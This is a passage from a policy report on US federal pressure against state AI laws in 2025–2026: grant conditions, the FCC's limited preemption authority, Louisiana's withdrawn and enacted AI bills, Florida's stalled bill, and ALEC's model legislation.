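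Free-market groups that wanted a national standard disagreed about using grants to get one. The day after the December 2025 order, Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns against government waste and regulation, called its funding conditions "a worrisome weaponization of federal grants". The group's *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025) is otherwise friendly to the order. Londoño considered the patchwork of state laws an existential threat to the AI industry, praised the idea of a task force to challenge unlawful state rules and wanted Congress to pass a national law.

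Londoño objected to the method. Past administrations had used federal money in ways that led to overreach on matters such as energy supply, and Londoño expected lasting damage to the economy and to federalism. The same concern applies to AI, since a later president who wanted strict AI rules could withhold grants from states that refused to adopt them. Londoño also urged the administration not to stretch the doctrine that limits state interference with interstate commerce in order to challenge state laws that are constitutional unless Congress acts.

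The Taxpayers Protection Alliance was responding to the order, not the July plan, which Thierer had supported. A group could accept the July provision but reject the order's wider conditions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor drew a similar line in her dissent in *Dole*. She agreed that Congress may require the highways it pays for to be safe, but not that it may use highway money to change state laws only distantly connected to road safety. Otherwise, she warned, Congress could regulate almost any part of a state's social, political or economic life. Her opinion would seem a more natural guide for a network that trains state officials to resist federal overreach than the drinking-age law she voted to strike down.

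Asking Congress to act carries a risk for these groups too, because Congress may choose a standard they dislike. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, the sponsors of the June draft, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But a summary that Trahan released on November 19, 2026 calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors face a Democratic House from January. A federal floor would leave California free to go further and could impose new duties in states that had chosen to do nothing.

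### The FCC's authority under the Communications Act

The plan's other provision on state law has the FCC assess whether state AI rules interfere with its work. If the FCC could override those rules, the administration would not need grants to influence the states. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in September 2025 that the agency was exploring whether it could preempt "heavy handed" state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

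Carr relied on two sections of the Communications Act. Section 253 bars state laws that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, any company from providing a "telecommunications service", and requires the FCC to preempt them. Section 332 bars states from controlling which companies may enter the mobile market or what they charge, but leaves other terms of service to the states. The analyst Blair Levin, quoted in Communications Daily's *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI* (2025), saw no state AI law that blocks companies from offering telecommunications.

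Carr described section 253 as covering laws that block "modern infrastructure". Public Knowledge points out that those words are not in the statute. An AI model is also not a telecommunications service. Even broadband no longer counts as one, because a federal appeals court held in 2025 that it is an "information service", a category over which the FCC has very little power.

This matters because the FCC can generally preempt state law only where it has authority to regulate, a rule set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025). In 2018 the FCC moved broadband into the lightly regulated category, dropped its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), an appeals court upheld the new classification but threw out the ban on state rules, reasoning that the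 FCC had given up the authority it needed to impose one. Two other appeals courts then let California keep its net neutrality law and New York cap broadband prices for low-income households. The FCC will have trouble arguing that states can't regulate a chatbot if they can cap the price of the internet connection people use to reach it.

Judge Stephen Williams's dissent in *Mozilla* offers the best reply. Williams thought a deliberate federal decision to leave an industry alone deserves as much protection from the states as a federal regulation does. Under the majority's approach, the FCC could keep the states out only by regulating heavily itself. But Williams agreed that an agency's power to preempt must come from Congress. He inferred that power partly from the FCC's continuing option to regulate broadband more strictly, an option Congress has not given the FCC for AI.

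Recent Supreme Court decisions make a creative reading even harder to defend. Since 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. They also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance, and Just Security argues that preempting state AI laws could easily be such a question. Courts also require an unmistakably clear statement from Congress before the FCC may interfere with how a state runs its own government. That requirement would probably protect laws on a state government's own use of AI.

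The FCC might still be able to preempt state AI laws in narrow cases. Courts have let it preempt some state rules on internet phone calls, a service closely tied to the ordinary telephone network. Section 253 might apply if a state stopped a phone company from using AI to run its network and the company could not provide service as a result.

In its inquiry, the FCC asked whether state limits on AI were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications, as quoted in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reported in January that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the inquiry. They argued that the question was too vague to support any action and that the FCC had no authority over AI. Few state AI laws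 seem likely to have the effect the FCC asked about anyway, since most have nothing to do with running a network.

Criticism from Spiwak, the president of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, carries particular weight because he wants Washington to preempt state AI laws. He calls preemption through the FCC "a Quixotic exercise in futility" and thinks Congress must provide the power. He also warns that if a court stretched the Communications Act to cover AI, the FCC would gain sweeping new authority, which a future commission could use to regulate the industry the plan was meant to free.

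## How did the groups use the plan and later federal threats in state legislatures?

Lawmakers who dropped AI bills in 2026 usually blamed the December 2025 order and its threat to broadband money, and rarely mentioned the July 2025 plan. The best evidence comes from Louisiana, where the Pelican Institute campaigned against the broadest bills while the governor's office asked sponsors to withdraw their bills.

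### Louisiana's AI bills

Louisiana's legislature met from March 9 to June 1, 2026. The Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) counted nearly 20 AI bills, and The Center Square, a news service, counted at least 23. The bills covered subjects including health insurance, hiring, political advertising and chatbots for children.

Louisiana's House Bill 734, from Republican Josh Carlson and three colleagues, proposed an AI bill of rights. The bill (Louisiana Legislature, *House Bill No. 734*, 2026) lists nine rights, including a parent's right to control a child's use of AI and the right to know whether one is talking to a machine. The list was largely symbolic, because the same section provides that it creates no new rights.

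The binding rules came afterwards. A company offering a companion chatbot, designed to keep up a relationship with its user, would have needed a parent's consent before giving a minor an account. Parents could have read every conversation, limited the hours of use and received a warning if the child mentioned self-harm. Operators of any bot would have had to remind users every hour that they were not talking to a person. The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, and a minor could have won up to $10,000 in damages if the company knowingly or recklessly mishandled their account.

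House Bill 791, the "People's AI Act", was closer to Colorado's approach. The Pelican Institute's *Louisiana AI Legislative Update* describes a bill that would have required monthly assessments of whether AI developers were reducing risks defined by the attorney general.

### The Pelican Institute's campaign

Pelican accepted that both bills addressed real harms but thought existing consumer protection law could deal with them better. It warned that the monthly assessments would make AI too expensive for small businesses. It also said HB 734 would regulate "all AI technology". That was an exaggeration, since most of the bill concerned chatbots and personal data, but some definitions were very broad. The hourly reminder would have applied to customer service bots, and the limits on selling personal data would have covered any business that "implements" AI.

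*Louisiana's AI bills should avoid the pitfalls of the 'Terrible Ten'*, an op-ed by Pelican's senior vice president, Erin Bendily, made a more careful argument. It compared HB 734 to a Florida bill and HB 791 to Colorado's law, relying on the same national report that Texas Policy Research used against HB 149. Bendily supported bills against deepfake pornography, election interference and fraudulent robocalls, and thought some disclosure rules could help consumers.

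Neither the update nor the op-ed mentions the July plan or the December order, but the update links to a Center Square story about the threat to Louisiana's broadband money. In that story, Bendily said some of the bills "may be deemed overly burdensome". Pelican therefore helped spread the warning, though its own case against the bills was about cost and innovation.

After several sponsors had given up, the Pelican Institute turned to a third federal document, the legislative framework that the White House released in March 2026. Pelican's *Breaking the Cycle of Bad Regulation* presents the framework as guidance for state legislation and says sponsors cited it as a strong reason to pause. But the White House had addressed the framework mainly to Congress, and the sponsors who explained their decisions to reporters talked about the order and the broadband money.

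Pelican could not testify on HB 734 because the House dropped the bill before any committee hearing. Pelican is not known to have testified on the other AI bills.

### The threat to Louisiana's broadband money

The Center Square reported that Louisiana could risk roughly $800 million, but that figure is the state's whole allocation from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Josh Fleig, chief innovation officer at the state's economic development agency, told the news service that the order threatened only "non-deployment" funding. This money is left over after construction and can pay for things like telehealth and digital skills training.

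The order did not threaten the money for building rural networks, but some lawmakers seem to have thought it did. Vincent Cox, a Republican representative, withdrew two bills, one restricting AI copies of a person's voice or likeness and the other requiring employers to disclose their use of AI. He told the Louisiana Illuminator that "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money".

Jay Luneau, a Democratic senator, gave up Senate Bill 246, on health insurers' use of AI, for the same reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) noted that federal officials had still not explained what counted as an onerous law. Neither Cox nor Luneau could have known whether their bills would cost the state federal money.

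The order alone had not deterred legislators, who began filing their bills in February, two months after President Trump signed it. Cox said they heard "grumblings" only after filing. Governor Jeff Landry's office then asked several of them, including Cox, to withdraw their bills. Senate President Cameron Henry spoke with the White House twice and, according to the local radio station ALT 92.3, gave it a list of the legislature's AI bills. Henry had also heard from people worried about restricting technology that hospitals and other businesses already used.

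Business groups applied pressure too. The Center Square reported that the Louisiana Association of Business and Industry sent a memo against SB 246, warning of compliance costs and citing the December order. The memo used the order much more directly than anything Pelican published. Luneau promised the association amendments, then abandoned the bill.

The Louisiana Illuminator describes Pelican as working closely with Landry, so the institute may have had influence that its publications don't reveal. The outlet did not report that Pelican had asked the governor's office to intervene.

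### What passed in Louisiana

In interviews around March 30, six legislators from both parties confirmed they were shelving seven AI bills, while five others were still pursuing at least six. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB734* (2026), the official history of Carlson's bill, shows that the House withdrew it the same day. HB 791 never left the House Commerce Committee.

Six AI bills completed the legislative process, according to the Louisiana House of Representatives' *Session Wrap* (2026). Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026) explains several of them in detail.

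| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HB 734 | AI bill of rights | Withdrawn March 30 |
| HB 791 | "People's AI Act" | Remained in committee |
| HB 425 | Consumer protection for people dealing with AI | Remained in committee |
| SB 246 | Health insurers' use of AI | Withdrawn May 28 |
| HB 119 | AI-generated nude and sexual images | Act 782 |
| SB 42 | Using AI to create child sexual abuse material | Passed both chambers |
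| SB 110 | Training AI on children's images to produce such material | Act 211 |
| HB 475 | Telling patients when AI transcribes a visit | Act 649 |
| HB 639 | AI imitations of public figures in campaign calls | Act 559 |
| HB 459 | AI-altered images, audio and video in political ads | Act 806 |

The successful bills fit Bendily's distinction between targeted measures and broad regulation, but Pelican wasn't necessarily responsible for their success. The bills on sexual images of children passed their first chamber without opposition. HB 119 was a response to a case in Lafourche Parish in which a middle school student allegedly made fake nude pictures of classmates. The White House had also said in its March framework that states should remain free to protect children.

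That exemption for child safety does not explain the laws on elections and medical transcription, which passed despite the threat to broadband funding. HB 459, on political ads, allows prison sentences of up to two years for people who break its disclosure rules intending to deceive voters or damage a candidate. The House first passed the bill by only 67 votes to 34, but the final version passed easily, and Landry signed it on June 9, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB459* (2026).

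The legislature also removed the term "artificial intelligence system" from a data privacy bill, SB 386, before Landry signed it on May 29. The Senate had copied the wording from Texas, where HB 149 had introduced it. In *Louisiana Becomes the Twenty-Second Privacy State*, Lee, Loring and colleagues (2026) see the deletion as part of a national retreat from regulating AI by name, but they offer no direct evidence that federal pressure caused the deletion. The law still covers many AI systems through its rules on automated profiling.

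### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

In Louisiana the governor's office discouraged AI bills, but in Florida the governor was their leading advocate. In early December 2025, Republican Ron DeSantis announced an AI "Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's companion chatbots and require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a machine. After Trump signed the order later that month, DeSantis said that an executive order "can't block the states", according to *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order* (Costeines, 2025). He also expected his proposal to be consistent with Trump's policy.

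The Florida Senate passed the bill, SB 482, with bipartisan support. The House version sat in committee for almost two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Speaker Daniel Perez preferred to leave the subject to Washington. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that Perez said Trump had made it clear that the federal government should be in charge. DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't acting.

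Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) reported that DeSantis was trying to revive the bill in a special session due to open on April 28. In mid-June, Levy still cited Florida as a Republican-led state that had held back, but did not discuss the special session.

On the day the July plan was released, the James Madison Institute, Florida's SPN affiliate, had urged state lawmakers to follow it. That advice does not show whether the institute opposed SB 482, because a group can oppose broad regulation of AI developers and still support parental controls. Levy and Bloomberg Government's March report both attribute the resistance in the House to Perez's deference to Washington, and neither mentions the institute.

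In Louisiana, Pelican used the failure of Florida's bill as an argument. It pointed out that HB 734 resembled a bill that had just died in another Republican state, and presented HB 734's withdrawal as part of the same pattern.

### White House pressure in other states

In several other states, administration officials objected directly to lawmakers. The White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative. The bill, which would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, failed.

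Republican sponsors in Nebraska and Tennessee narrowed similar bills to cover only chatbots after White House officials contacted lawmakers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that the White House had suggested the changes and had called that morning. One person familiar with the matter said the contacts were part of wider conversations between administration and state officials about the president's priorities, while others considered them improper pressure.

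In Missouri, senators resisted a bill on liability for harm caused by AI, mainly because they feared losing nearly $900 million in remaining broadband funds, according to Quinn (2026) in *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds*. In Virginia, threats from the administration helped kill several bills, according to WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026).

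The administration achieved much of this without carrying out its financial threat. As of mid-June, Levy had found no indication that it had withheld money from any state over an AI law.

### ALEC's model bills

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes limited government and free markets, offered sympathetic legislators a set of bills to introduce, which the July plan did not provide. ALEC is a membership organization of more than 2,000 state legislators, whereas SPN's affiliates are think tanks. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) presents seven of ALEC's model policies.

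The most ambitious is the Right to Compute Act, which would recognize a right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The state could restrict that right only by showing that the restriction was necessary and narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest". Courts apply a very similar test to laws that restrict fundamental rights such as free speech. Ordinary business regulation usually needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose.

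Suppose a state with this act required landlords to audit their AI tenant-screening software for bias. If a landlord challenged the rule, the state would have to prove that the rule served a compelling interest and that a narrower rule would not be enough. The examples of compelling interests in ALEC's toolkit include fighting fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and managing risks at critical infrastructure. Preventing discrimination is not among them, so the state might also have to argue that it is a compelling interest.

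ALEC drew partly on a 2025 Montana law for its model act. The model act would probably restrain state agencies and local governments more than future legislatures, which can generally amend or override an earlier statute. A constitutional amendment would bind legislators more firmly, and New Hampshire considered one.

Ohio's House Bill 392, on which SPN's affiliate the Buckeye Institute testified, has the same central idea.

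The other model policies are more modest:

- Two would extend existing criminal laws to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images.
- One would confirm that discrimination remains illegal when someone uses AI to carry it out.
- One would ban taxes that single out AI.
- One would create a state AI office and let companies test products under temporary relief from some rules.
- A resolution would support free-market solutions and the enforcement of existing law.

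Morabito's short account of federal policy mentions the July plan's goals of faster innovation and less red tape and the December order's task force for challenging state laws. It leaves out the plan's funding provision and the threat to broadband money. ALEC mainly argues that existing laws already cover many of the harms people fear from AI. Its members adopted the free-market resolution and the deepfake models in 2023, well before either federal document existed.

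### AI laws enacted in 2026

States enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, about 10 percent fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. The count comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The number of states enacting such laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29.

Federal pressure and legislative calendars may each explain part of that fall. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and ten of the states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1. California, one of the states expected to act later in the year, has since enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to a December statement from the technology trade association CCIA (2026).

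Broadband money also has no clear link to whether states enacted AI laws. In July, states without new AI laws had larger BEAD allocations on average, about $921 million compared with $742 million for states with them. But Babwah Brennen calculated that adding California to the states with new laws would reverse the difference. Party control also made little difference, as 61 percent of states under full Republican control and 69 percent of those under full Democratic control had enacted an AI law.

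These totals don't show how many bills lawmakers abandoned or weakened. Louisiana enacted several AI laws before July, but its legislators had also shelved at least seven bills.

The subjects of the new laws changed more than their number. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, eight of them under full Republican control. Efforts to pass broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost entirely collapsed, and Colorado scaled back its own. Babwah Brennen thinks the December order may have helped steer states toward child safety and data centers, two subjects it exempted from its plans for federal legislation.
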